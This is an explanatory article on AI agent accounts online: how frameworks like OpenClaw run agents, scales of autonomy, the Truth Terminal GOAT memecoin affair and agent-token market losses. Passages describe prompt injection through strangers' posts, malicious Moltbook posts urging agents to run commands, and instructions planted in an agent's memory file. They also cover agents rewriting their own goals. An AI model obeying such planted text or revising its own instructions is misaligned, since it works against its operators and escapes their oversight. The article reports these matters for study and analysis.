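# Autonomous AI agents as participants in online discourse

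## What an agent account is and who can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer prompts. An agent account is a social media account, blog or mailbox whose public messages come from such an agent. Since 2023 people have set up agents that post on social networks, promote cryptocurrencies, raise money for charity and write to journalists, and a few agents have published attacks on named people. Some of these agents ran for long stretches with little human direction, while others had a person doing much of the steering. The two can look identical from outside, so readers have to ask how much of a message a human decided. That question rarely comes up with ordinary speakers, and answering it requires some knowledge of how agents work.

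### The parts

An agent's language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it does nothing between requests and keeps no record of them. It looks like a continuous participant only because of the ordinary software around it, called the framework. Much of the public evidence from 2026 concerns one open-source framework, OpenClaw. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a two-week trial of OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory setting. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can stop it.

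An agent runs in a simple loop. The framework sends the model text, and the model returns either a finished reply or a request to use a tool, such as "fetch this page". The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude models, repeated until the task is done. Words like "decide" and "refuse" are shorthand here for observable behaviour, as Shapira and colleagues specify for their own agents.

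What an agent can do depends on its tools. Common ones are a browser, an email account and a posting interface, which lets software publish on a platform without anyone opening the site. Some agents also have a crypto wallet, software that holds the secret key to an address on a public ledger. Anyone who can use the key can spend the coins held at that address, and no one needs permission to send more coins there. Memecoins have mattered most in the history of agent accounts. They are cryptocurrencies with no product behind them, and their price depends on attention, so an agent that attracts attention can move the price without trading.

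The persona file, named SOUL.md in OpenClaw, is a plain-text document with instructions about who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It includes instructions to have opinions, be competent and be discreet with private material, and it ends with an invitation to rewrite it: "This file is yours to evolve." Most operators can change an agent's character without programming, by editing a page of English.

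An agent's memory is also text, and the model "remembers" last week only in the sense that the framework gives it last week's notes again. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the text files that persist between sessions, including operating rules, notes about the user, daily logs and a curated long-term memory. Gaps in those instructions and notes show up in the agent's behavior. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop.

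The last element is the scheduled wake-up, a timer that starts the agent without a human prompt. OpenClaw long called this a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how ordinary scheduled jobs replace it. One of these, the "Proactive check", comes with a standard setup and normally runs every 30 minutes. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that agents typically woke at intervals of four hours or more on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Li used the regularity of posting to estimate how many ran unattended.

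Posting on a schedule does not make an account an agent, since scripted bots have done that for many years. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes how the scheduler in the Hermes framework can run both kinds. A job can start an agent, or it can use a "no-agent mode", which runs a script and sends its output verbatim without a language model. Someone who writes a script to announce earthquakes decides the form of every message in advance, whereas an agent's operator chooses a character, some tools and perhaps an aim, and learns what the agent posted by reading it.

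### One wake-up, step by step

In an invented example, Dana wants to raise money for an owl sanctuary. She has given an agent named Wren a microblog account, a browser and a persona file that describes a cheerful, precise bird enthusiast. A scheduled job runs Wren every hour with a standing instruction to answer questions and to post when there is news. It is 14:00 on a Tuesday and Dana is at work.

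1. The timer fires. Nobody acts at this point. Dana could have paused the job at any time beforehand.
2. The framework assembles the prompt from the persona file, the rules, recent memory, the list of tools and the hourly instruction. Nobody reads the result. Dana could have edited any of the files that morning, and so could anyone else with access to her machine.
3. The model asks for the account's notifications and the framework fetches them. Dana could have installed a filter that blocks certain tool requests, but she has not.
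4. A stranger has asked what share of donations goes on running costs. The stranger's words now sit in the same prompt as Dana's instructions. No human at Dana's end has seen them.
5. The model requests a web search, opens the sanctuary's annual report and finds a figure of 12%. Nobody checks whether the report is the latest one.
6. The model drafts a reply and asks to publish it. An approval step belongs here if Dana wants one: the run would wait until she answered. She has not set one up, so the framework passes the text on. The platform could still refuse it, with a rate limit or a spam filter.
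7. The reply appears. The agent writes "running costs are 12%" in its memory and the run ends. Dana may read the log tonight and delete the reply, by which time the stranger may have donated. If the figure was out of date, the next wake-up starts from the same error.

OpenClaw can restrain an agent before it publishes, either with code or with instructions in the prompt. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documents hooks, small programs that can block a tool request or cancel an outgoing message. The prompt instructions are weaker. The default rules in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* say to ask first before emails, tweets and public posts, and the persona template says "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." A model will often follow these instructions, but they can't stop the post if it doesn't, and Dana's standing instruction arguably counts as having asked. So when an operator says after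 a mishap that the agent "was told to check with me", it matters a great deal whether a hook enforced the check or it was only an instruction in the prompt.

### Who can shape a message

Dana obviously influenced Wren's reply, but the model's developer had already trained it to answer in certain ways. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count the minds, if any, in a language model, discusses a theory called the persona selection model. According to this theory, a model can play many characters, and training after the initial stage makes the helpful assistant a privileged one. A persona file therefore writes over an existing character.

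An operator can set an agent's routine as well as its persona. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each about every 20 minutes. All thirteen had the same seven-step checklist: look at notifications, read the newest posts and pick three, comment, upvote, follow, post "if inspired", and save the time of the visit. No human chose the words of any comment, but the checklist required comments at every visit and made new posts optional. The number of comments therefore reflects the researchers' instruction rather than spontaneous sociability.

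Platforms also steer agents by deciding what appears in the feeds they read. Moltbook went further by supplying a file of suggestions about how to take part. Li found that content in line with those suggestions drew 4.9 times as much engagement as other content. A theme may therefore become popular on such a platform more because of the company's file than because of any agent or operator.

Anyone whose words an agent reads may be able to steer it. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, a person who was not an agent's owner talked it into resetting its email client to protect a secret. Other agents can also steer an agent through what they write. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts as malicious, including attempts to get reader agents to install untrusted add-ons or run commands on their operators' machines. People can be persuaded by posts as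 well, but an agent can treat a stranger's post and its operator's instructions as one continuous text, which people don't usually do.

The last influence on an agent is the agent itself, which can edit its own files. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) lists the possible sources of such edits: a human directly, a human through a request to the agent, the agent unprompted, or some other process with enough access. It cites a demonstration by Cisco researchers, who changed the behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, across sessions and projects by planting instructions in its memory file. This range of sources complicates attribution, which means establishing whether a message came from the agent's own process, its operator, or a human posing as an agent, because a line in a persona file does not reveal its author. OpenClaw's template instructs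 the agent to tell the user about changes, and its documentation recommends keeping the files under version control, which would show when a line appeared. Only the conversation logs are likely to show whose idea it was.

### Four degrees of autonomy

With so many hands involved, "autonomous" is close to useless as a yes-or-no label. A four-step scale does better, provided that it grades messages and not accounts:

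1. **Written:** a human writes the post, and the agent at most passes it on.
2. **Approved:** the agent drafts the post and a human approves it before it appears.
3. **Delegated:** a human sets the goal and leaves. The agent picks topics, words and moments.
4. **Self-revising:** the agent also changes its goal or its standing instructions.

Wren's reply was delegated. If Dana types an announcement herself that evening, the same account has moved to the first step. Many real messages fall between steps. An operator who says "post something about the new aviary now" has decided the topic and the timing but not the wording, and saying so is more informative than assigning the message to a single step.

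*Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects a number of other scales. The most similar to this one is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, which is roughly Dana's position on Tuesday afternoon. The paper also describes "meaningless approvals", given by a user who has stopped paying attention, and this weakness applies to the approved step too. An operator who clicks yes forty times a day has formally approved forty posts, but in practice those posts may be closer to delegated.

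The self-revising step is the hardest to establish. An agent reaches it when it alters what it is supposed to pursue or how it is supposed to behave. Writing to its own memory is not enough, since nearly every delegated agent does that. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation built to detect such changes. Each agent starts with a fixed profile of values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and may revise a separate current version. In pilot data the agents added 111 boundaries, of which 27 concerned self-deception. The paper notes that self-description, behaviour and underlying preferences need not match. If an agent writes "I now value honesty above reach", someone still has to check whether its posts change.

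### What "goals of its own" can mean

News stories about agent accounts often say that an agent "wanted" something. The phrase covers at least three different things.

An **assigned goal** is an aim that the operator gives the agent, like Wren's fundraising. The agent may find ingenious ways to pursue it, but the aim is Dana's. A **configured character** is the one described in the persona file, such as a contrarian who picks fights or a mystic with a new religion. Even if nobody assigned the individual fights, somebody wrote the character that led to them. A **disposition** is a tendency that comes from the model's training and shows up across tasks and operators. Only a disposition belongs to the model in any strong sense, though a company's training produced it.

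Dispositions can be quite undramatic. The agents of Shapira and colleagues had timers and could schedule their own work, but they rarely did so, and went back to their operators for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. That happened with two different models and several owners, which suggests a trained habit of deference. (Scheduled jobs also often failed until a software update midway through the study, so part of it may have been broken plumbing.)

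In principle, experiments can distinguish the effects of an agent's assignment, its persona file and its model's dispositions. An experimenter can withdraw the assignment to see whether the agent stops pursuing it, and replace the persona file to see whether a trait disappears. If the trait survives both changes, the experimenter can keep all the files and change the model. A trait that then disappears was probably a disposition of the first model.

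Wilson and colleagues ran a version of this comparison. With the model held constant, an agent whose persona file called for rare, confident statements averaged 9 words per message, and one with an explainer's persona averaged 261. With the default persona file held constant, the averages for four other models ranged from 96 words (GPT 5.4) to 216 (Claude Opus 4.7). Both character, set by the persona file, and the model's disposition affected length, and character had the larger effect. The comparison somewhat favors the persona file, because the wake-up message in that arm told the agent to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", and length is about the easiest trait to write into a file. There was also only one agent per setting.

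Giving an agent a persona may change the substance of its advice less than its voice. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, gave one model several personas and asked for advice. A sceptical character and an earnest one sounded very different, but they gave nearly the same core recommendations on how to respond to a friend's weak novel and to a colleague who takes credit for one's work. The sceptic added precautions, such as gathering evidence before going to a manager. The model seems to have a disposition that persists across personas, but this could also just be the advice any sensible adviser would give. Testing the same personas on another model would decide between these explanations, but that comparison is missing.

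The most direct test is to give agents no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with only an automatic prompt to continue whenever they stopped. The agents stacked towers, laid out patterns and invented ball games. The obvious explanation was their persona file, which described a curious, easily bored character, so the researchers also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt. Any activity that persists without the file could reflect a disposition of the agents themselves, although the blocks, rock and ring on the island may also have encouraged stacking and throwing.

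An agent's behaviour may well come from its surroundings rather than its persona. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) kept the decision structure of a task constant and changed the story around it, and the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. An agent that turns combative on a combative forum may be showing the forum's influence. To find out, someone would have to run the same files and model in a calmer setting.

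An agent's memory can also distort the result of the persona-file test. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from cautious to decisive, let it accumulate memories under the new description, and then restored the old one. On a score assigned by another model, over just five tasks, 68% of the shift remained. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped either persona or memory between agents in twenty pairs. Either swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor's measured behaviour, and memory moved it slightly further than persona. All twenty pairs shared one donor, a strongly authoritarian character, so the exact figure may not hold for other donors. Still, a tester who replaces the persona file but leaves the memory in place could easily mistake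 the old character for a disposition, so the test has to remove the memory too.

Outsiders can almost never do any of this. They see only the posts and sometimes a persona file that the operator chose to publish afterwards. The nearest substitute arises by chance, when an operator changes the model or rewrites the persona partway through and says when, so other people can compare the posts from before and after the change.

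## Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin

Truth Terminal is an agent account on X that became famous in October 2024, when it endorsed a new memecoin called GOAT and the coin's market value passed $500 million in about ten days. Its operator is Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand. Ayrey has explained in several interviews which steps he controlled, so the human role is documented in fair detail, though mostly by his own account.

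### From two chatbots to one account

On 19 March 2024 Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website where two instances of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talked to each other endlessly. One conversation produced a scripture called the "Gnosis of Goatse". Goatse is an extreme sexual image that pranksters have tricked people into opening since 1999, and the scripture treated it as a divine revelation. Walker (2025) reports in the BBC feature *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* that Ayrey goaded the chatbots. A month later Ayrey published a mock research paper about the religion with Claude as co-author, according to Blockworks' timeline of the affair, *Preaching the Goatse gospel*.

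Ayrey then fine-tuned Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, by continuing its training on a smaller body of text. The text included transcripts of his chats with Claude Opus, which he had used as a diary about memes, past relationships and psychedelics. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the text came to maybe 500 megabytes. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000 for Bitcoin* says he started with a "base" version of Llama 3, which lacks the later training that produces a helpful assistant.

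Truth Terminal's character therefore came from training rather than from a persona file. That makes its fixation on Goatse something like a disposition, but one that its operator, Ayrey, put there. Ayrey partly disagrees, because he believes the fine-tuning only gave access to material already inside Llama. Training a different base model on the same transcripts would show how much Llama contributed.

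The account first posted on 17 June 2024. Ayrey had connected the model to a program called World Interface, which he says lets it open applications, browse the web and read its X feed. On 7 July it mentioned Goatse on X for the first time, according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*.

Around the same time, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began to exchange posts with the account. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked him for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Ayrey says that Andreessen first checked with him privately that Truth Terminal was truly autonomous; Andreessen did not answer the BBC's request for comment. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards the investor, but gave no evidence. According to The Information's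 *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!*, Andreessen initiated the contact, following the bot "seemingly out of nowhere" and then flattering it.

The bot also pitched Andreessen a token of its own, which only people who had interacted with it enough would be able to buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users started replying to the account in the hope of qualifying. This was three months before a coin existed.

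### The endorsement

By October the bot was posting about "Goatseus Maximus". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes its plan to keep "writing about it until I manifest it into existence". On 10 October somebody created a memecoin with that name, GOAT for short, on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create one. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* gives only a username for the creator. An anonymous account with few followers then replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to the coin.

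Ayrey himself told the bot about the coin, writing, "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin," as quoted in Unchained's *GOAT How AI Agents Talking Turned Into a 268 Million Memecoin Religion* ("degens" are reckless traders). He also asked it several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin. A language model can continue the same prompt in many ways, and Ayrey told Walker that all of the continuations amounted to "yep, I endorse this", so he approved the post, which endorsed GOAT as "a funny meme that has people excited".

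Blockworks' *Infinite memecoins* describes how crypto traders then coaxed a wallet address out of the bot and sent it nearly two million tokens. Memecoin investors often make such gifts to public figures, hoping the recipient will promote the coin and raise the value of the tokens they kept. The bot went on to post more about GOAT, and Ayrey also praised the coin online. He soon complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and said he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions.

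### Why the figures disagree

Reports from October 2024 put GOAT's market value from $19 million to almost $900 million, mainly because the price was changing so fast. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. There are about a billion GOAT, so a price of $0.52 means a market value of about $520 million.

The $150 million figure comes from a viral X post by AISafetyMemes, which the Daily Dot covered that week. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* gave a figure nearly twice as high a week after the endorsement. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024) recorded several prices up to 25 October, and CryptoRank's *Goatseus Maximus* lists the all-time peak.

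| Date in 2024 | Market value of GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October, at launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| First days | $19 million | Squiffs |
| Mid-October | $150 million | Daily Dot |
| About 16 October | $268 million | Unchained |
| Week after the endorsement | Just under $300 million | Blockworks |
| 20 October | About $520 million | Lazar |
| About 22 October | $450 million | Blockworks |
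| Before 24 October | Over $800 million | Blockworks |
| By 25 October | Almost $900 million, then about $700 million | Lazar |
| 17 November | $1.36 billion | CryptoRank |

Some retellings also confuse the coin's value with the bot's wealth. The Daily Dot summarised the viral post as a claim that the AI was essentially worth $150 million. Truth Terminal held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth roughly $290,000 at that valuation. The value of these tokens passed $1 million on 20 October, and the headlines about the first AI millionaire refer to this.

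The holdings later grew far larger, though Walker gives two figures for their peak in 2025, $50 million and $66 million. Even at the record price of $1.36, the original gift of 1.93 million GOAT was worth only $2.6 million, too little to explain either figure. People kept sending GOAT and other coins, and before long GOAT was no longer the wallet's largest holding, as Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reported. Both peak figures are paper values, which a large sale would have pushed down.

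### What was left by 2026

GOAT lost nearly all of its value. Walker put it at around $80 million in October 2025. BitMEX's *Delisting of Illiquid Contracts* (2025) announced that the exchange had dropped GOAT on 24 December for lack of trading interest. Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* lists GOAT's value as $13.77 million on 12 August 2026, and Walen's *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)* (2026) lists it as $19.49 million on 25 September, both about 99% below the peak.

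The bot's fortune depended less on GOAT by then. At some point Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, in a private deal. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that he required the tokens to be "held responsibly".

IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as saying early on that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust. In early 2025 he set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that is to own the wallets, intellectual property and other digital assets until the law lets an AI own property. He says he wants the bot to "own itself" eventually. In October 2025, Walker still described the arrangement in the future tense. By then the account had nearly 250,000 followers, and Ayrey was also running a venture-backed research lab. Even after the transfer, people will have to sign on the Truth Collective's behalf, so the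 money would have a different human custodian and perhaps stricter rules.

### Who decided what

The endorsement was a single post, but its topic, wording and publication had different levels of autonomy on the four-step scale, and the money has to be assessed separately.

Several people shaped the topic. Ayrey introduced Goatse to the model through his goading and his choice of training text, and the model returned to it for months. A stranger made the coin, and Ayrey asked the bot what it thought of it. But The Information writes that the bot hyped GOAT "unprompted" by its operator. This is hard to reconcile with the message in Unchained and Ayrey's own account to Walker, unless "unprompted" means only that he did not ask for praise. The description fits the later posts better, since traders were constantly mentioning the coin and their mentions reached the model. Ayrey therefore came close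 to delegating the general theme to the model, but he asked the question that led to the endorsement.

The model produced the **wording**, and Ayrey chose among its drafts, which can greatly affect the result. If only 5% of a model's drafts endorse a coin, the chance that at least one of twenty drafts does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a curator who wanted an endorsement would probably find one. Ayrey says every draft endorsed the coin, in which case his choice had much less influence. By his account, the wording falls between approved and delegated.

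**Publication** was at the approved step because Truth Terminal can't post without Ayrey's input. He told Walker that removing this check would be easy but "irresponsible". He generates alternatives when a draft is truly horrible, and otherwise tries to pick the draft closest to what the AI seems to mean. He considers anything else cheating. Lazar describes less intervention, with Ayrey filtering out racism and choosing which posts the bot replied to. ChainCatcher's coverage of the July grant had already mentioned a review before release, so the check predates the coin. Squiffs was wrong to call the profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence".

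A human had full custody of the money, which is the lowest step of the scale. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them coins, but Lazar points out that this was futile because the bot could act only through Ayrey. People sent GOAT to an address that Ayrey controlled, although *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025), which treats Truth Terminal as the most famous crypto agent in the wild, says that the bot "was given a crypto wallet" containing GOAT.

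By 25 October 2024, Ayrey also reported holding 1.25 million GOAT of his own, then worth over $800,000. Blockworks says all the tokens in both wallets were gifts, and together they made up only about 0.3% of the supply. Still, Ayrey approved each post about the coin and stood to gain when its price rose.

### An artwork or a speaker

One can read the affair as an artwork with a human curator. Ayrey is a performance artist, he trained the model on his own diary, and he chose what the public saw. He told Agnew that he selects branches and navigates "into branches of novelty", which amounts to editing. According to Lazar, he had also signalled in August that he intended to do something like the GOAT coin, which is hard to reconcile with the story that it took him by surprise. Fabian Stelzer, who founded a platform for building AI agents, compared the bot's followers to "an audience wanting to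 suspend their disbelief". Kevin Munger, a political scientist, accepts that it is art but sees in it a preview of tools that "convince people to send their owners money".

On the other reading, Truth Terminal was a speaker whose obsession with Goatse moved a market. It had posted about Goatse for three months before anyone made the coin, and had proposed a token of its own in July. The coin's name, Goatseus Maximus, came from its posts. If Ayrey is right about the branches, the endorsement would have been much the same if someone else had chosen the drafts. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, through its humour, "to take actions on its behalf", though he was no longer sure where in the arrangement the agent was.

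The two readings disagree about whether the posts would have been different under another curator. The uniform branches are the best evidence that they would not, but the agreement could reflect the prompt as much as any settled tendency in the model. A model given a message about a coin based on a joke it often repeats, or a feed full of traders cheering for that coin, is likely to write in favour of it on every run. Running the model on a neutral prompt, or on one that described GOAT as a scam, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

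Buyers, at any rate, seem to have paid for the idea of an AI speaker. The price plummeted in October when someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a human was writing, and it recovered afterwards. This is evidence about what traders believed, and they could believe it whether or not it was true. It does suggest that many of them did not regard Ayrey's approval as disqualifying, since Blockworks had reported it by about 22 October and the price went on rising for weeks. (Whether a post like this counts as an assertion by the bot is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

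It is harder to say how much of the rise the endorsement caused. Andreessen's grant had already given the bot an audience, the AISafetyMemes post spread the story further, and swarms of automated accounts were promoting new coins on X. Lazar mentions another AI account, Fi, which also had a coin launched in its honour, but that coin did not take off. People tell the story of GOAT because the coin succeeded, so while it can show that an agent account with a human approving its posts could help set off a billion-dollar speculation, it can't show how often such endorsements work.

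The evidence about autonomy has a different weakness, because it comes mainly from Ayrey, who operated the bot, edited its output and held the coin. His admission that he approved every post is easier to trust than his claim that every branch endorsed the coin. He had little to gain from the admission, since the story of an AI acting freely was worth more without it, and other reports agree with him. The claim about the branches makes his own role look smaller, and only a saved record of the drafts and prompts could confirm it. The trading is easier to check because public ledgers record it. Later crypto agents also offer cases for comparison. One is Zerebro, whose paper *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) cites the GOAT endorsement as proof that AI-generated stories can have economic effects.

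## AI agents as cryptocurrency influencers: what market records show

GOAT's success prompted a wave of agent accounts with their own tokens. The best known were aixbt, which posted tips about coins, Luna, a virtual pop singer, and Zerebro, which wrote surreal jokes. CoinGecko estimated that the combined value of agent tokens more than tripled in the last quarter of 2024, from $4.8 billion to $15.5 billion, according to The Defiant's *Franklin Templeton Says AI Agents Will ‘Revolutionize’ Social Media, Sending Tokens Soaring*. *Eliza* (2025), a paper by developers of the ElizaOS framework, put the value of projects using that framework alone at over $20 billion, presumably by counting the full value of any project that used it at all. Prices peaked in January 2025 and then collapsed. Because public ledgers record the trades, there is far more numerical data on this episode than on most of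 the history of agent accounts.

### How an agent gets a token

ElizaOS, like OpenClaw, is software for running an agent. Trading is an optional add-on, so some ElizaOS agents can't trade. Virtuals Protocol is mainly a launchpad, a site where anyone can create an agent together with its token. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, count over 17,000 agents launched there by September 2025. Buyers of an agent's token must first acquire Virtuals' own coin, so demand for any agent's token adds to demand for that coin. The coin has kept its value much better than the agents' tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) values it at $409 million, about 90% of the total for 13 agent projects, while most tokens of individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

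Launchpads usually price a new token with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes such a curve on pump.fun. Suppose a simplified curve with no fees starts with 1,000 tokens and a notional 100 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), and always keeps the product of the two numbers at 100,000.

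1. Ana spends 25 SOL. The SOL side rises to 125, so the token side must fall to 800, and she receives 200 tokens.
2. An agent posts about the token. Ben spends 25 SOL and receives 133 tokens. Cleo then spends 25 SOL and receives only 95.
3. Ana sells her 200 tokens for 45.4 SOL, a profit of 20.4.
4. Ben sells next and loses 5.9 SOL. Cleo sells last and loses 14.5.

Ana's profit equals Ben and Cleo's combined losses. The post attracted the buyers whose money paid her, and it would have worked equally well if it had been false. An operator who holds the agent's token is in Ana's position. So are early followers, which gives them a reason to spread the agent's posts. The launchpad collects fees on trades whether traders gain or lose. All of them benefit from attention, and provocative posts are an easy way to get it.

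A higher price does not benefit the agent itself unless its software uses attention to shape what it writes next. According to *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, Zerebro used likes, shares and comments to refine its later posts, which could make them more provocative even if nobody asked for that.

The incentive can also favour restraint. *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path* (Khemani, 2025), a study of aixbt, credits the agent's popularity partly to its caution about small, risky coins. An account that gives tips every hour needs its readers to come back, unlike someone planning to sell tomorrow. Some token posts need no readers. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts on Moltbook over 61 days were instructions in token-minting protocols, which create units of a token.

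### What became of the best-known projects

aixbt gained over 300,000 followers in less than three months. According to Khemani, in January 2025 it posted about a token or topic at around ten past each hour and wrote more than 2,000 replies a day. Its token's only use was to unlock a research terminal, which took 600,000 tokens, then worth over $200,000. CoinGecko lists a peak price of $0.9426. By 14 November 2026 the price was $0.0125, according to CoinMarketCap's *Latest aixbt (AIXBT) News Update* (2026), which is 98.7% below the peak. LunarCrush recorded the account still posting in February 2026, to about 472,600 followers.

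Zerebro was Jeffy Yu's project (he is not the Yu of *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*). Yu writes in his paper that he gave the agent a wallet with a little SOL, and that it operated pump.fun's website by itself, filled in the details of a new token, launched it and promoted it to a market value of $13 million. Yu was describing his own product, and he published the paper while people were buying the token.

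Protos' *Zerebro founder Jeffy Yu faked his suicide* recounts that Yu appeared to die during a livestream in May 2025 and that a reporter later found him alive at his parents' house. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Founder of Zerebro token fakes his death, promotes new "legacy" coin* reports that his wallets had been cashing out Zerebro tokens worth around $1.3 million. CryptoRank's *Zerebro's founder Jeffy Yu doxed and found alive in his parents' house* says that the agent's X account was then suspended. In February 2026 an investor sued Yu and a co-founder in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026). According to ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death*, the suit alleges that they promoted fake AI, secretly controlled the supply of tokens and ran a hidden market-making operation, trading the token themselves to manage its market.

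ai16z began in October 2024 as a venture fund that an AI agent would supposedly manage, and later took the name ElizaOS. Yu and colleagues put the token's peak at $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025, more than 100 times the most the fund ever held. In April 2026 token holders filed a class action. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that they accused the founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders of controlling a fund marketed as autonomous. In an ElizaOS update (2026), a core developer replied that the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised.

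Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the team couldn't afford to fight it. He settled by handing over the remaining money, and in August 2026 he declared the token dead, though work on the software continues. Because of the settlement, no court decided how much the AI had controlled. The code might not have resolved the question either, because it can show that the software could trade but not whether the software or a person made a given trade.

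### What token holders gained and lost

In the main study of wallets and prices, Yu and colleagues followed 925,323 wallets holding the tokens of 11 agent projects on Solana, from October 2024 to November 2025, with a final valuation at the end of February 2026. They treated each daily increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's median price and each decrease as a sale, then added the paper gain or loss on the remaining tokens.

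The holders' combined gains peaked at $2.4 billion or $3.85 billion (the paper gives both figures), but they ended with a combined loss of $191.7 million. About 62% of wallets lost money and 28% made money. The tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks, while SOL's largest fall over the study period was 54%, so the general slump in crypto explains only part of the decline.

| Project | Wallets | Share with a profit | Median result | Combined result |
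|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | 26.1% | −$3.93 | about −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | 35.8% | −$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 23.7% | −$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6.2% | −$29.69 | about −$166 million |

The total net loss depends heavily on one little-known project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had about 1% of the wallets but accounts for about 87% of the loss. A single wallet there recorded a loss of $56.7 million. The method can't distinguish a purchase from a gift or a free distribution, so a wallet that received free tokens at the January peak counts as having bought them at the peak price. Some of the largest recorded losses, possibly including this one, could therefore be declines in the value of tokens that the owners received for free.

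The medians are more reliable, and they show that the typical wallet lost between one cent and about four dollars on the three largest projects. Many people apparently bought a tiny amount for fun, and a much smaller group won or lost large sums. Of the 259,016 wallets that made a profit, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion. One person can have many wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. The authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They interpret these results as signs of an immature market, not as evidence that anyone designed the platforms to make users lose.

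### Measuring the effect of a post

None of these losses show that an agent's posts moved prices. The standard tool for that is an event study, which compares a token's return after a post with the market's return over the same hours. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = token's return − market's return

Suppose an agent praises a token at 14:10, when it costs $0.100, and by 18:10 it costs $0.112, a return of 12%. If an index of agent tokens rose 9% over the same four hours, the abnormal return is 3 percentage points. A single result could be luck, so researchers average over many posts. The result also depends on the benchmark. If SOL rose only 2% that afternoon, measuring against it would give the same post an abnormal return of 10 points.

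A careful researcher also checks the token's price in the hours before the post. If the token had already risen by 15% since the morning, the agent may just have noticed the excitement. This is a serious problem when studying aixbt, which draws on what crypto users are already discussing. Khemani describes a token called MIRA that went from nothing to a value of $70 million within hours. Aixbt posted about it during that surge and got the project's purpose wrong.

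Researchers have also used market records to study human promoters. The Kelley School of Business describes a study of about 36,000 tweets by 180 crypto influencers up to December 2022. On average, the tokens gained 1.83% in the first day, lost over half of that gain within five days, and were down 6.53% after thirty. Ardia and Bluteau (2023), in *The Role of Twitter in Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dumps*, found that Twitter promotion drew attention to pump-and-dump schemes and notably affected abnormal returns before the event. Older automation doesn't seem to help holders much either. Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* covers a Yale study of over a million tweets about 48 cryptocurrencies, in which projects with more bot posts tended to have lower long-term returns.

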